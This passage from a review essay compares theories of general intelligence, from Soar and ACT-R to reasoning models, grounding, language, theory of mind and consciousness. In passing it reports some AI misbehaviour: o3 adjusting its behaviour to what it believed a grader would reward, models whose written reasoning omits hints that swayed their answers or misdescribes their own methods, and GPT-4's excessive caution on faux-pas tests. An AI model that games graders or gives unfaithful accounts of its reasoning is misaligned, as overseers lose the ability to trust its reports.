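If the comparison took 40 cycles, the robot thought for two seconds. Next time, the new rule applies at once and the robot doesn't reach an impasse. The rule includes only the facts that affected the result, so it also works in other buildings. But the robot then skips the reasoning that might have revealed a change, such as a new ramp beside the stairs.

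An impasse can also occur when the rules propose nothing, or when the agent has selected an action without knowing how to carry it out. A substate can reach its own impasse, which produces a subgoal within a subgoal. Impasses explain well why a learner driver has to think about every gear change and an experienced driver doesn't. They explain less well how much thought a decision deserves, because a tie between two brands of toothpaste causes the same kind of impasse as a tie between two medical treatments, unless a programmer adds rules about stakes and deadlines.

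ACT-R includes the cost of time more directly. When several rules fit the situation, it usually picks the one with the highest utility, a number that it adjusts after each reward:

U ← U + α(R − U)

U is the rule's utility and α is the learning rate. R is the reward minus the number of seconds between using the rule and receiving the reward. Suppose a child can find 8 + 5 by counting, which takes four seconds and always works, or by recalling the answer, which takes half a second and works 60% of the time. If the reward is 10 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the utilities settle around 6 for counting and 5.5 for recall, so the child usually counts. Once practice makes recall 90% reliable, its utility rises to 8.5 and the child switches to recall. The child never has to calculate the trade-off, because earlier rewards have already adjusted the utilities.

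ACT-R can also merge two rules that it often uses in succession. The merged rule starts with a low utility, and ACT-R has to relearn it several times before it uses it instead of the original two. Soar uses a new rule immediately, but researchers had to change it to need repetition too in order to match how people learn skills.

The architectures differ more over memory. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of slots, called buffers, each holding one item. An ACT-R model therefore has to keep storing intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieving them, and it can forget them, as people do when they lose their place in a long sum. Soar's working memory has no size limit, which makes capable agents easier to build, but as a result Soar explains little about why people lose their place.

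### The Common Model and the brain

ACT-R and Soar have so much in common that in 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom combined the shared features into the Common Model of Cognition. Its five components are perception, action, working memory, procedural memory, and long-term memory for facts and experiences. They communicate mostly through working memory.

In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data* (2021), Stocco, Sibert and colleagues tested whether the brain has this layout. They matched each component to a brain region. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, which uses the same approach, matches working memory to the prefrontal cortex and procedural memory to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Stocco and colleagues then used brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task to compare the Common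 Model's pattern of connections with six alternatives. Three of these arranged the regions in a hierarchy, and three connected them all to a central hub. The Common Model fitted much better on every task.

The three creators of the Common Model helped write the study, which compared the model with rather simple rivals. But *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data* (Hake, Sibert and Stocco, 2021) inferred a network from the same kind of data without assuming the Common Model, and that network shared many of the model's connections. The result is therefore decent evidence about which parts of the brain influence which. It doesn't test whether those parts use rules and symbols, or whether thought has a 50-millisecond cycle, because a very different mechanism could have the same connections.

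### How reasoning models use extra time

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer immediately, it can't do more computation for a hard question than for an easy one of the same length. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Each extra token allows more computation, and later steps can use the text as working memory. Reinforcement learning makes sequences that end in right answers more likely, including any checking and backtracking they contain.

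When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on competition mathematics. Each time OpenAI multiplied the thinking time by a fixed factor, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount. If going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 adds five percentage points, for example, the next five points take another 2,000 tokens and the five after that take another 4,000. Eventually the improvement isn't worth the extra thinking, though that point comes much later for a mathematical proof than for a restaurant recommendation.

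Thinking for longer can also stop helping. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues kept a model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. This raised its score on a mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, but the gains then levelled off, and forcing it to continue too often could trap it in repetitive loops. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) summarises other work in which accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer. Such curves can mislead if they compare different questions, because models tend to write more on hard questions, which they get wrong more often anyway.

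Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, avoided that problem by following individual attempts. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step and made it answer. On a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, a small open model called MM-Eureka scored 38.6% with no reasoning and 48.2% with its usual amount. It would have scored 59.5% if it had always stopped the first time it had the right answer. The 11.3-point gap between the last two scores comes from problems where it reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Across the study, models usually did this because they made logical errors or misread the picture.

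The 59.5% is an upper limit, since only someone with the answer key could stop at the right moment. It also includes lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options after each of ten steps would be right at the end 25% of the time, but right at some point 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues point out that models abandoned right answers more often on questions without options (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the reverse of what luck alone would produce. That is a reasonable reply, although the questions without options may also have been harder.

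Making the models stop earlier removed up to half of the unnecessary reasoning but didn't reduce the number of right answers they abandoned. To keep those answers, the models apparently needed a better way to identify reliable conclusions.

These models were all small, so the results may not apply to the strongest models. The system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture found its proof on the third day, so long runs clearly help on some problems. But memory can matter more than extra thought, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

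### Confidence, stopping and asking

To decide whether to keep thinking, an agent needs to estimate how likely its current answer is to be right, which is a form of metacognition. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. But its confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A student who gets 70% of the questions right and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers to check.

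Pretraining should make a language model fairly well calibrated. Its loss is lowest when it gives a probability of 70% to something that happens 70% of the time, so both overconfidence and underconfidence raise the loss. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was very well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining, but less so after the training that turned it into an assistant. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that common benchmarks encourage overconfidence, because a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". If a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 3 and "I don't know" scored 0, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure.

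Deciding whether to ask for help involves the same calculation. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure which of two folders its user wants to delete. If deleting the wrong one loses 100 points and asking loses 5, the expected loss from going ahead is 20, so it should ask. If it were 97% sure, the expected loss would be 3 and it should go ahead. An assistant that is 97% sure when it should be 80% sure would therefore skip a question it ought to ask.

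*CogRec* describes a Soar agent that queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, then stores the response as a rule so that it doesn't have to query the model again. This works when the agent lacks a rule, but a wrong rule doesn't cause an impasse, so the agent never queries the model.

People have more information than this about their own minds. In 1965 Joseph Hart showed that people who couldn't recall an answer could still predict, better than chance, whether they would recognise it. ACT-R and Soar mostly lack this ability. Each keeps numbers about its memories and rules, such as a fact's activation or a rule's utility, but Laird points out that the agent's own rules can't read them. The agent can detect that a retrieval failed or was slow. Laird suggests letting the rules read a retrieved fact's activation as a sign of confidence, though the agent would then have to learn what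 the number means.

### Models' reports about themselves

A language model's description of its own reasoning may be wrong. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It had learned to explain addition separately from learning to add.

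Written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer, too. Yanda Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. People also fail to mention things that influence their choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position.

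Some of a model's self-reports do contain information that an outside observer lacks. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict how they would respond to various prompts. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, but only on simple tasks. In a more direct test in 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model's network and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. The conversation didn't contain the answer, so these correct reports must have depended on the model's internal state.

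These experiments used older models, and the success rates may have changed, but the results suggest that accuracy varies with the kind of report. A model can decide when to stop without observing how it adds, because that decision depends on how often it is wrong, which it can learn from feedback on its answers.

### Where the theories put the limits

Wang designed NARS to work with limited resources. It gives every task and belief a priority, works on many of them in small steps, and reports the best answer it has found so far. It can replace that answer with a better one if time remains. It doesn't need to choose a stopping point in advance, but it can't guarantee a good answer by any particular deadline.

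Reward maximisation can explain why an agent learns to stop thinking only if slower answers receive less reward. Prediction at scale explains calibration better than it explains stopping, because text rarely records how long its author thought. An agent must therefore learn when to stop mainly through reinforcement learning, so what it learns depends on what developers choose to reward.

Active inference penalizes changes in belief, since free energy rises as an agent's beliefs move away from what it expected beforehand. This penalty doesn't measure how much computation the change required. An agent can calculate for hours and change its beliefs only slightly, while a loud bang can change them a lot in an instant. Chollet's measure leaves computation out, so a system doesn't score higher for thinking quickly or for knowing when to stop.

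## Whether bodies, language, other minds and consciousness are required

Every human adult has a body, grew up among other people and is conscious, and nearly all have learned a language. Since people are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, it is hard to tell which of these it depends on. It is also easy to confuse needing something to acquire an ability with needing it to use the ability. A child needs other people to learn to read, but an adult who can read could keep reading alone on an island.

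### How symbols get their meaning

The best-known argument for requiring a body starts with meaning. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering written questions in Chinese by following a program's rules for matching shapes. His answers could be as good as a native speaker's, yet he wouldn't understand Chinese. He concluded that a computer running the program wouldn't understand it either. Critics replied that the room as a whole might understand Chinese, even if the person inside didn't.

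Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how the symbols could come to mean anything. Suppose someone with no first language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols that they don't understand. A system that connects symbols only to other symbols is in the same position, and any meaning its output has comes from the people who read it. Harnad's solution starts with the senses:

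1. Seeing a horse leaves an internal copy of its shape. By comparing copies, an animal can tell two horses apart, but it can't yet recognise either as a horse.
2. With experience, the animal learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys.
3. The word "horse" becomes a name for whatever has those features.
4. Words with this kind of grounding can define others. Someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" can recognise a zebra at first sight after hearing that it is a striped horse.

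Because words can be defined using other words, very few need a direct link to the senses. In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues found that about 1% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the rest.

Researchers are deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Harnad argues in *Language writ large* (2025) that ChatGPT doesn't understand what it writes, and that its words depend on the sensory experience of the people whose text it learned from. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that models avoid the problem of connecting words to the world without solving it. By contrast, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the right patterns of word co-occurrence might be enough for understanding if they have the right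 causes.

Part of the disagreement is about what "grounding" means. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's distinction between referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it is about, and sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to perception and movement. Perception can connect a word to a thing, but people also refer to things they have never perceived, such as dinosaurs, by relying on other people's contact with the evidence. If this indirect grounding is enough for a person to think about dinosaurs, it is hard to see why it could never be enough for a model.

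Text seems to leave out some of what people know about sensation and movement. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by language models. The models' ratings matched people's fairly well on features such as emotional tone, less well on sensory features, and worst on features related to movement. Models also trained on images did better on the visual features. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such comparisons as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses. But text conveys more about the senses than one might expect. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that GPT-4's ratings reproduced the broad structure of people's, and in 2019 Marina Bedny and colleagues found that people blind from birth distinguish verbs such as "glance"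 and "stare" much as sighted people do.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

The strongest argument that intelligence requires a body is that a body gives an agent a reason to think. An animal has to stay fed, warm and uninjured in a changing world, and some theorists, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, believe that rationality depends on this need. A related argument is that people build abstract ideas from bodily experience, as when they speak of grasping a point. Both arguments may be true of people but not of every intelligence. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza found that five people born without arms recognised and understood hand actions as well as anyone else, so even people can understand an action without having performed it.

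Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that survival is just a difficult long-term goal in a complicated environment, and that a digital environment could pose equally difficult ones. By grounding, they mean that symbols have consistent links to things outside the symbol system. A file name can have such a link to a file, so grounding doesn't require a physical presence. They define intelligence by four properties, and the best language-model agents appear to have all of them to some degree:

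- *Motivation* is the ability to rank situations as better or worse for a goal. Predicting text doesn't provide a ranking, but reinforcement learning does. The late version of o3, for example, changed its behaviour according to what it believed the grader would reward.
- *Prediction* is what pretraining teaches. Ma and Narayanan think that this property alone needs no grounding.
- *Understanding of causes* comes from acting and observing what changes. A model that only reads can't do this, but an agent that operates software can, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them.
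- *Learning from experience* is difficult for a model with frozen weights, which keeps nothing after a conversation ends. But Ma and Narayanan also count changes outside the agent, so a model that keeps notes on earlier tasks qualifies.

This is a good argument that a body isn't necessary, but a weaker one that grounding is necessary. Ma and Narayanan show that an agent with all four properties would satisfy five well-known definitions of intelligence, but that doesn't show each property is necessary. They add that prediction alone satisfies none of the definitions, which doesn't rule out an intelligence built on something else, such as deduction. They also overstate the need to interact, since someone who reads the report of a drug trial can learn what the drug does without giving it to anyone.

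Chalmers (2024) describes a possible counterexample to the claim that thought requires senses in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*. This "pure thinker" has never had senses or mental images, but it might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The idea doesn't seem contradictory, so Chalmers considers such a thinker possible unless someone finds a hidden feature of thinking that requires senses, and he doesn't think the evidence points to one. A concept like "red" may depend on sensory experience, but there is little reason to think that "two" must.

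A pure thinker would still lack general intelligence, because nobody could give it a task and it couldn't act on its conclusions. General intelligence therefore needs some way to receive information and affect the world, but a text connection may be enough. Ma and Narayanan expected artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, since the physical world is so much richer than a simulated one. The most capable systems of 2026 instead work mainly through text, images and software. (A plumber does need hands, or a robot's, but a system can be general without being able to do every job.)

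Most of the candidate theories are compatible with this conclusion. AIXI needs only a stream of inputs and a choice of outputs. Wang thinks that a symbol's meaning comes from a system's experience with it, so the symbols of a machine with unusual senses would still have meanings, though different from ours. The equations of active inference require only a boundary that signals can cross, although supporters of the theory often stress the body.

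### Language as a tool for thinking

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that language creates much of human intelligence and doesn't merely express it. A vocabulary is a collection of abstractions that earlier speakers worked out, and learning an abstraction is far easier than inventing it. Almost any child can learn to count, for example, though few people could invent exact numbers. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with their own gestures. These adults held jobs and handled money, but when they had to lay out as many objects as they had been shown, they often made small mistakes with sets larger than three.

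These adults show both that language matters and that people can manage a good deal without it. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews further evidence from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, who could still do mathematics, make plans, reason about causes and work out what someone else believed.

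More recently, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two patients, S.A. and G.S., whose grammar was so poor that they struggled to tell who did what in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". In one logic task, they had to work out the rule that changed one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40, about as well as people without brain damage. Both also scored well above average for their age on a standard test of visual patterns. The researchers also scanned the brains of healthy adults. The language areas responded only slightly when people worked out a rule, and harder logic problems activated them no more than easier ones did.

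Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, object that such case studies rely on patients who have mainly lost grammar, and who may still know what words mean and be able to talk to themselves silently. Patients who can't match a word to a picture tend to reason badly. The objection applies to S.A., who did well at matching words to pictures in an earlier study, *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas too, so a patient can lose language and reasoning together even if neither depends on the other. This is a good reply, and the brain scans support it. The patients provide strong evidence that adults can reason without grammar, and weaker evidence that they can reason without words.

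Both patients had learned to speak long before their injuries, so their cases don't show that a person could have developed the same abilities without language. Research on reasoning about other people's beliefs suggests that language matters more while an ability is developing. Deaf children with no access to a sign language have trouble with this kind of reasoning, as Lupyan and colleagues point out, while adults who lose their language can usually still do it.

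Language is therefore better treated as an unusually powerful tool that helps produce other abilities than as a requirement for general intelligence. A theory should explain why learning other people's symbols helps so much. Prediction at scale explains this well, because text already contains the abstractions that a network needs. ACT-R and Soar fit the aphasia results better because their rules aren't sentences in any natural language, but those results don't show that people think in rules.

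### Understanding other minds

An agent that lives among others has to predict them, and they may be trying to predict it. Many researchers think this pressure drove the evolution of human intelligence. It is hard to extend that claim to all intelligent animals, because octopuses can open jars and solve simple puzzles, yet they live mostly alone, and their mothers die around the time they hatch.

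Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. In a standard test, Sam finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the question is what Sam thinks is in it. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave a wide range of such tests to language models and people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on most of them, but it did badly at recognising faux pas, such as a guest insulting a vase without realising that the host made it. It tended to answer that there wasn't enough information to tell what the guest knew. When the researchers asked whether the guest was more likely to have known or not, it usually answered correctly, so the problem was excessive caution. In 2025 Winnie Street and colleagues tested reasoning about nested mental states, such as what Ann thinks Bob wants Carol to believe. Bakshi reports that GPT-4 outperformed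 adults at six levels of nesting.

Natalie Shapira and colleagues found in 2024 that models did much worse when the stories were reworded or altered. Tomer Ullman had shown that a small change could matter. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam expected chocolate.

A model can score high and still be fragile in this way. Suppose it relies on the rule that people believe the label on a container they haven't opened. It will get every ordinary version of the story right and every version with a transparent container wrong. If a test has 95 ordinary stories and 5 transparent ones, the model scores 95%, but it scores zero on a test made up entirely of transparent ones. The second test measures whether the model's method works beyond the familiar stories that make up most of the first.

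A model can fail an altered story for reasons other than a poor understanding of minds. In 2024, Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues examined the story with a transparent bag and concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees the bag will recognise what is inside. This mistake about what the person can see then leads to a mistake about what the person believes. Researchers should give people the altered stories too, since people sometimes misread them.

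Other work tests whether models use what they infer. A 2024 study by Yuling Gu and colleagues gave models short stories, such as one in which a shopper picks up a sealed tube of mouldy crisps. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that the person in the story wouldn't know about the problem, but it predicted their behaviour correctly only about half the time. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. In 2025 Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argued that researchers also disagree about what counts as success, because some want models to match people's answers and others want them to reach those answers the way people do.

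A theory that explains prediction and planning may not need a separate principle for other minds, because other agents are part of the environment. But they are a particularly difficult part. AIXI, for example, can't consider the possibility that it has met another AIXI, because none of the environments it considers can contain one. In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein avoided this problem by giving agents a broader set of hypotheses.

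### Knowledge accumulated across generations

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. They lived on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate, but grew weaker however much they ate, and died. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that made it safe. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses this case to argue that people owe their success less to individual brainpower than to techniques that many generations improved and passed on, often without anyone knowing why they worked.

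This helps explain why children copy actions that seem useless. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box, including some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees skipped the useless steps, while the children copied them. Skipping them was more efficient in this task, but a cook who skipped every step that seemed useless when preparing nardoo could be poisoned.

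Henrich's argument limits what a theory of a single mind has to explain. Calculus took many people centuries to invent, so nobody could derive it from a description of one brain. The theory should instead explain how an individual learns from others, including how the individual chooses whom to copy and when to do something different. Learning from others still requires a capable individual, since a dog raised in a mathematician's house doesn't learn calculus.

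Culture also changes the capacity to learn, so the theory can't treat it as only a supply of facts. Someone who knows written numerals can learn bookkeeping much faster than an equally bright person who doesn't. A test of the first person measures their brain together with what they learned from their culture, just as a test of a language model measures the network together with its training text. Chollet's measure counts inherited ideas as priors or experience, so it would score someone who reinvented long division higher than a child who learned it at school, even though people become capable mainly by learning from others.

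### What consciousness might be for

Here, being conscious means having experiences, such as tasting coffee or feeling a toothache. Newell put self-awareness on his list but admitted that its function wasn't clear to him. The developers of ACT-R shared his doubt and gave their own theory a poor grade on this criterion.

Researchers' most common functional account of consciousness is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, most of them unconscious, and compete for access to a workspace with very little room. Information that gets in becomes available to all the other processes, so a person can remember it, talk about it and use it in a plan. For example, a driver may steer for miles without noticing the road, but the sight of a child stepping off the kerb quickly affects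 the driver's braking, speech and later memory.

Some evidence suggests that this sharing helps with multi-step reasoning. In 2009 Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene showed people digits too briefly for them to see consciously. The participants could still perform one simple operation on an unseen digit better than chance, but not two in succession. Global workspace theory's account of the brain is less secure. In 2025 a large group of researchers, including supporters of rival theories, published tests of predictions that both sides had agreed on in advance. They didn't find the burst of activity that the theory predicted would occur when an image disappeared. Some results also went against its main rival, integrated information theory.

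Even if the theory is right, it explains the function of sharing information but not why sharing it should feel like anything. ACT-R and Soar each have a working memory whose contents are available to all their rules, and few people think either program has experiences. Harnad argues more generally that even if a robot could do everything a person can do, it would still be unclear why feeling was needed.

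The best argument that experience is necessary comes from blindsight, a condition in which damage to the visual areas of the brain leaves people unable to consciously see part of their surroundings. When asked to guess, some of these patients can point accurately to objects in the blind area, but they rarely use that information unprompted. This may be because they lack the experience of seeing, or because the information never reaches the processes that start an action, an explanation that doesn't involve experience.

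A theory of general intelligence needs to explain how a system with limited capacity selects information and makes it widely available, which is already part of thinking with limited resources. We don't yet have a reason to include conscious experience in the theory. The models that proved new theorems in 2026 would settle whether consciousness is required if we knew they weren't conscious, but there is no agreed way to find out.

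## How the theories compare across the whole list

Each of the seven theories looks strongest on the phenomena it was mainly designed to explain. ACT-R grew out of research on human memory, for example, and Chollet's account starts from unfamiliar tasks. A comparison across the whole list is fairer, but it has to distinguish covering a phenomenon from explaining it.

### The Newell Test

In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, two of ACT-R's developers, graded ACT-R and classical connectionism on the Newell Test, a set of 12 criteria they had condensed from Newell's lists. Classical connectionism is a tradition of fairly simple neural networks that flourished from the 1980s, and today's language models descend from it.

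Anderson and Lebiere first planned to give letter grades to ACT-R alone. When reviewers persuaded them to add a second theory, they decided they couldn't credibly judge a rival against their own. They therefore compared each theory only with itself, giving it one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst".

| Criterion | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | mixed | better |
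| Real-time operation | worse | best |
| Behaviour that serves needs | better | better |
| Vast knowledge | worse | mixed |
| Robustness to the unexpected | mixed | better |
| Combining knowledge | worse | mixed |
| Natural language | better | worse |
| Self-awareness | worse | worse |
| Learning | better | better |
| Development | better | worse |
| Evolution | worst | worst |
| Realisation in the brain | best | worse |

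Anderson and Lebiere fixed the totals in advance to be equal, but the two theories have the same grade on only four criteria. The useful result was the differences between their grades on the other criteria, which the totals hide.

ACT-R did best on real-time operation because every step in an ACT-R model takes a specified time. The theory implies, for instance, that nobody can see a signal and press a button in under a tenth of a second. Students in Anderson and Lebiere's classes built models that predicted how long people would take without adjusting any numbers to fit the data. In connectionist models, the link between processing steps and seconds was often arbitrary. Connectionism did badly on vast knowledge partly because of catastrophic forgetting.

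The grades reflect the research of 2003, and some are out of date. Anderson and Lebiere wrote that connectionist models were hardly ready to take the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Twenty years later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing section. GPT-4 isn't a classical connectionist model, but its score suggests that the low grade for vast knowledge reflected the limits of the networks of 2003 more than those of neural networks in general.

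### Objections to the test

In a commentary published alongside the test, the developmental psychologists Claire O'Loughlin and Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that connectionism is a toolkit and not a theory. A researcher can use a network to model a mind with a lot of innate knowledge or one with almost none, so it makes little sense to grade connectionism as a single theory.

James McClelland, a founder of connectionism, and three colleagues thought that their own version did have testable principles. One is that the activity of the network's units is inherently variable. They added it after an early model of how people recognise letters in words fitted the data fairly well but got the exact size of context's effect wrong. They suggested that Newell might have accepted the approximation and moved on to another topic, and that a test of breadth could discourage such detailed work.

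A more damaging objection, from the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli, is that architectures such as ACT-R are computationally universal, so they rule out almost nothing a programmer might want a model to do. When a model succeeds, the reason may be its program rather than the architecture.

His example was the English past tense. Children often say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. An ACT-R model by Niels Taatgen and Anderson reproduces this by learning a general "-ed" rule that competes with remembered exceptions. The model also explains why irregular verbs tend to be common, since people can't recall an exception they rarely use. Tadepalli replied that any learner with noisy data needs many examples to learn an exception, so the frequency of irregular verbs isn't special evidence for ACT-R.

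Other details of the past tense do help tell the theories apart. McClelland and colleagues pointed out that 59% of irregular past forms in English end in "d" or "t", as "kept" does, so they are partly regular. In the ACT-R model, either the rule or a memory produces the whole word, so the resemblance to regular forms is a coincidence. In a network, the connections that add a "t" sound to "like" also help produce "kept".

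Taatgen, although he works on ACT-R, thought the test should penalise false predictions. Suppose there are 100 conceivable patterns of behaviour and people show 20 of them. One theory allows 18 of the 20 and five that never occur, while another allows all 100. The second theory covers more of the real patterns, 20 to 18, but it would have allowed anything people did. About 78% of the patterns the first theory allows are real, compared with 20% for the second. Taatgen's example of a pattern that ACT-R excludes is a language whose common verbs are regular and whose rare ones are irregular.

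In their reply, Anderson and Lebiere said they had never meant to pick a winner or declare a theory false. They cited Herbert Simon's view that it is more useful to find out how a theory is wrong than whether it is. They agreed that a final test should give the most weight to accurate predictions, perhaps half the total. They also accepted the psychologist Richard Young's proposal to replace universality with compliancy. A model is compliant if it mostly lets the architecture determine what happens, and a good architecture should make it easy to model what people find easy. If a programmer has to work against the architecture to produce a result, the architecture gets little credit for it. This is a good answer to Tadepalli, although nobody had yet worked out how to measure compliancy.

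### Cognitive and generative theories

In the more recent *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, Rosenbloom (2025) compares cognitive theories, such as Soar and ACT-R, with generative theories based on large language models. He helped create Soar, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he finds serious faults in both kinds of theory. He distinguishes a system's architecture, meaning its fixed structures and processes, from the full system, which also includes its knowledge. Which kind of theory does better often depends on whether he is comparing architectures or full systems.

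| Criterion | Architecture alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: does it match the phenomena? | hard to test for either | testable for both, and easier to compare for generative systems |
| Lawfulness: does it consist of coherent, general principles? | generative ahead | cognitive ahead |
| Usability: is it complete, clear and feasible to compute? | generative simpler, cognitive more complete | cognitive clearer, generative more complete |
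| Beauty: does a clear theory yield a lot from a little? | generative clearer, cognitive more powerful | cognitive clearer, generative more powerful |
| Comprehensiveness: does it cover the whole mind? | cognitive ahead | generative ahead |

A few equations describe the network behind a language model, whereas Soar requires a long description or a large body of code. But after training, the network's knowledge consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read, while people can read the rules in a Soar program. Centaur, one of Rosenbloom's examples, is an open language model trained further on the results of 160 psychological experiments. This training helps it predict what people will do, but psychologists can't tell from its connections why people do it.

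Rosenbloom also argues that generative architectures lack online learning (learning during use) and the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call System 2. He allows that writing out intermediate steps adds a limited form of this reasoning.

The claim about reasoning no longer holds for full systems. The system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture worked on it for days, and GPT-6 Astra formed and tested hypotheses about unfamiliar games. The network itself still has no component for deliberation. Deliberation comes from feeding the network's output back in and from habits that reinforcement learning has strengthened, so a missing component is no longer a good reason to expect a missing ability. Cognitive architectures also have less of an advantage in reflection than the comparison implies, because the rules in Soar and ACT-R mostly can't read the numbers attached to their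 own memories.

The claim about online learning has held up better, since most commercial models still do not change their connections during use. But it applies only to the network, because a system that keeps notes can learn online without changing its network.

### Seven theories and nine phenomena

The next table compares all seven theories on the main phenomena. Two of the original seven phenomena each take up two rows, because some theories explain only half of them. The marks mean the following:

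- *Derives it*: the phenomenon follows from the theory's basic assumptions.
- *Builds it in*: the theory assumes the ability, or adds a part that supplies it.
- *Exhibits it*, short for "exhibits it without explaining it": systems based on the theory show the phenomenon, but the theory doesn't adequately explain why.
- *Silent*: the theory offers no account of the phenomenon.

| Phenomenon | Universal AI | Reward maximisation | Active inference | Cognitive architectures | Wang | Prediction at scale | Chollet |
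|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities rise together | silent | silent | silent | derives it | silent | derives it | builds it in |
| Abilities come apart | silent | derives it | silent | derives it | derives it | derives it | derives it |
| Learning from experience | derives it | builds it in | derives it | builds it in | builds it in | exhibits it | silent |
| Solving unfamiliar tasks | derives it | builds it in | builds it in | builds it in | builds it in | exhibits it | builds it in |
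| Adapting to change | derives it | builds it in | derives it | builds it in | builds it in | derives it | silent |
| Acquiring goals | builds it in | builds it in | builds it in | builds it in | derives it | exhibits it | silent |
| Predicting and planning | derives it | builds it in | builds it in | builds it in | builds it in | exhibits it | silent |
| Exploring | derives it | builds it in | builds it in | builds it in | silent | exhibits it | silent |
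| Thinking with limited resources | silent | builds it in | silent | builds it in | builds it in | exhibits it | silent |

Many of these marks are open to dispute, including those for universal artificial intelligence. That theory has the most derivations, but all five describe an agent with unlimited computing power. For example, AIXI can solve unfamiliar tasks without forming concepts because it considers every program. The result for exploration is weaker than the others because it depends on the choice of programming language.

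Almost any ability helps an agent earn reward, so supporters of reward maximisation would probably write "derives it" in nearly every row. But usefulness alone doesn't produce an ability. Squirrels can't read, for example, even though reading would help them find food. The theory relies on a learner powerful enough to acquire whatever is useful, but doesn't specify that learner. AIXI gets better marks because Hutter specified the learner exactly.

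Active inference derives learning and adaptation from its central principle, because an agent that reduces free energy updates its beliefs. Planning and exploring depend on a second quantity, expected free energy, which doesn't follow from the first. The modeller also supplies the agent's preferences and usually chooses which features of the world it can represent.

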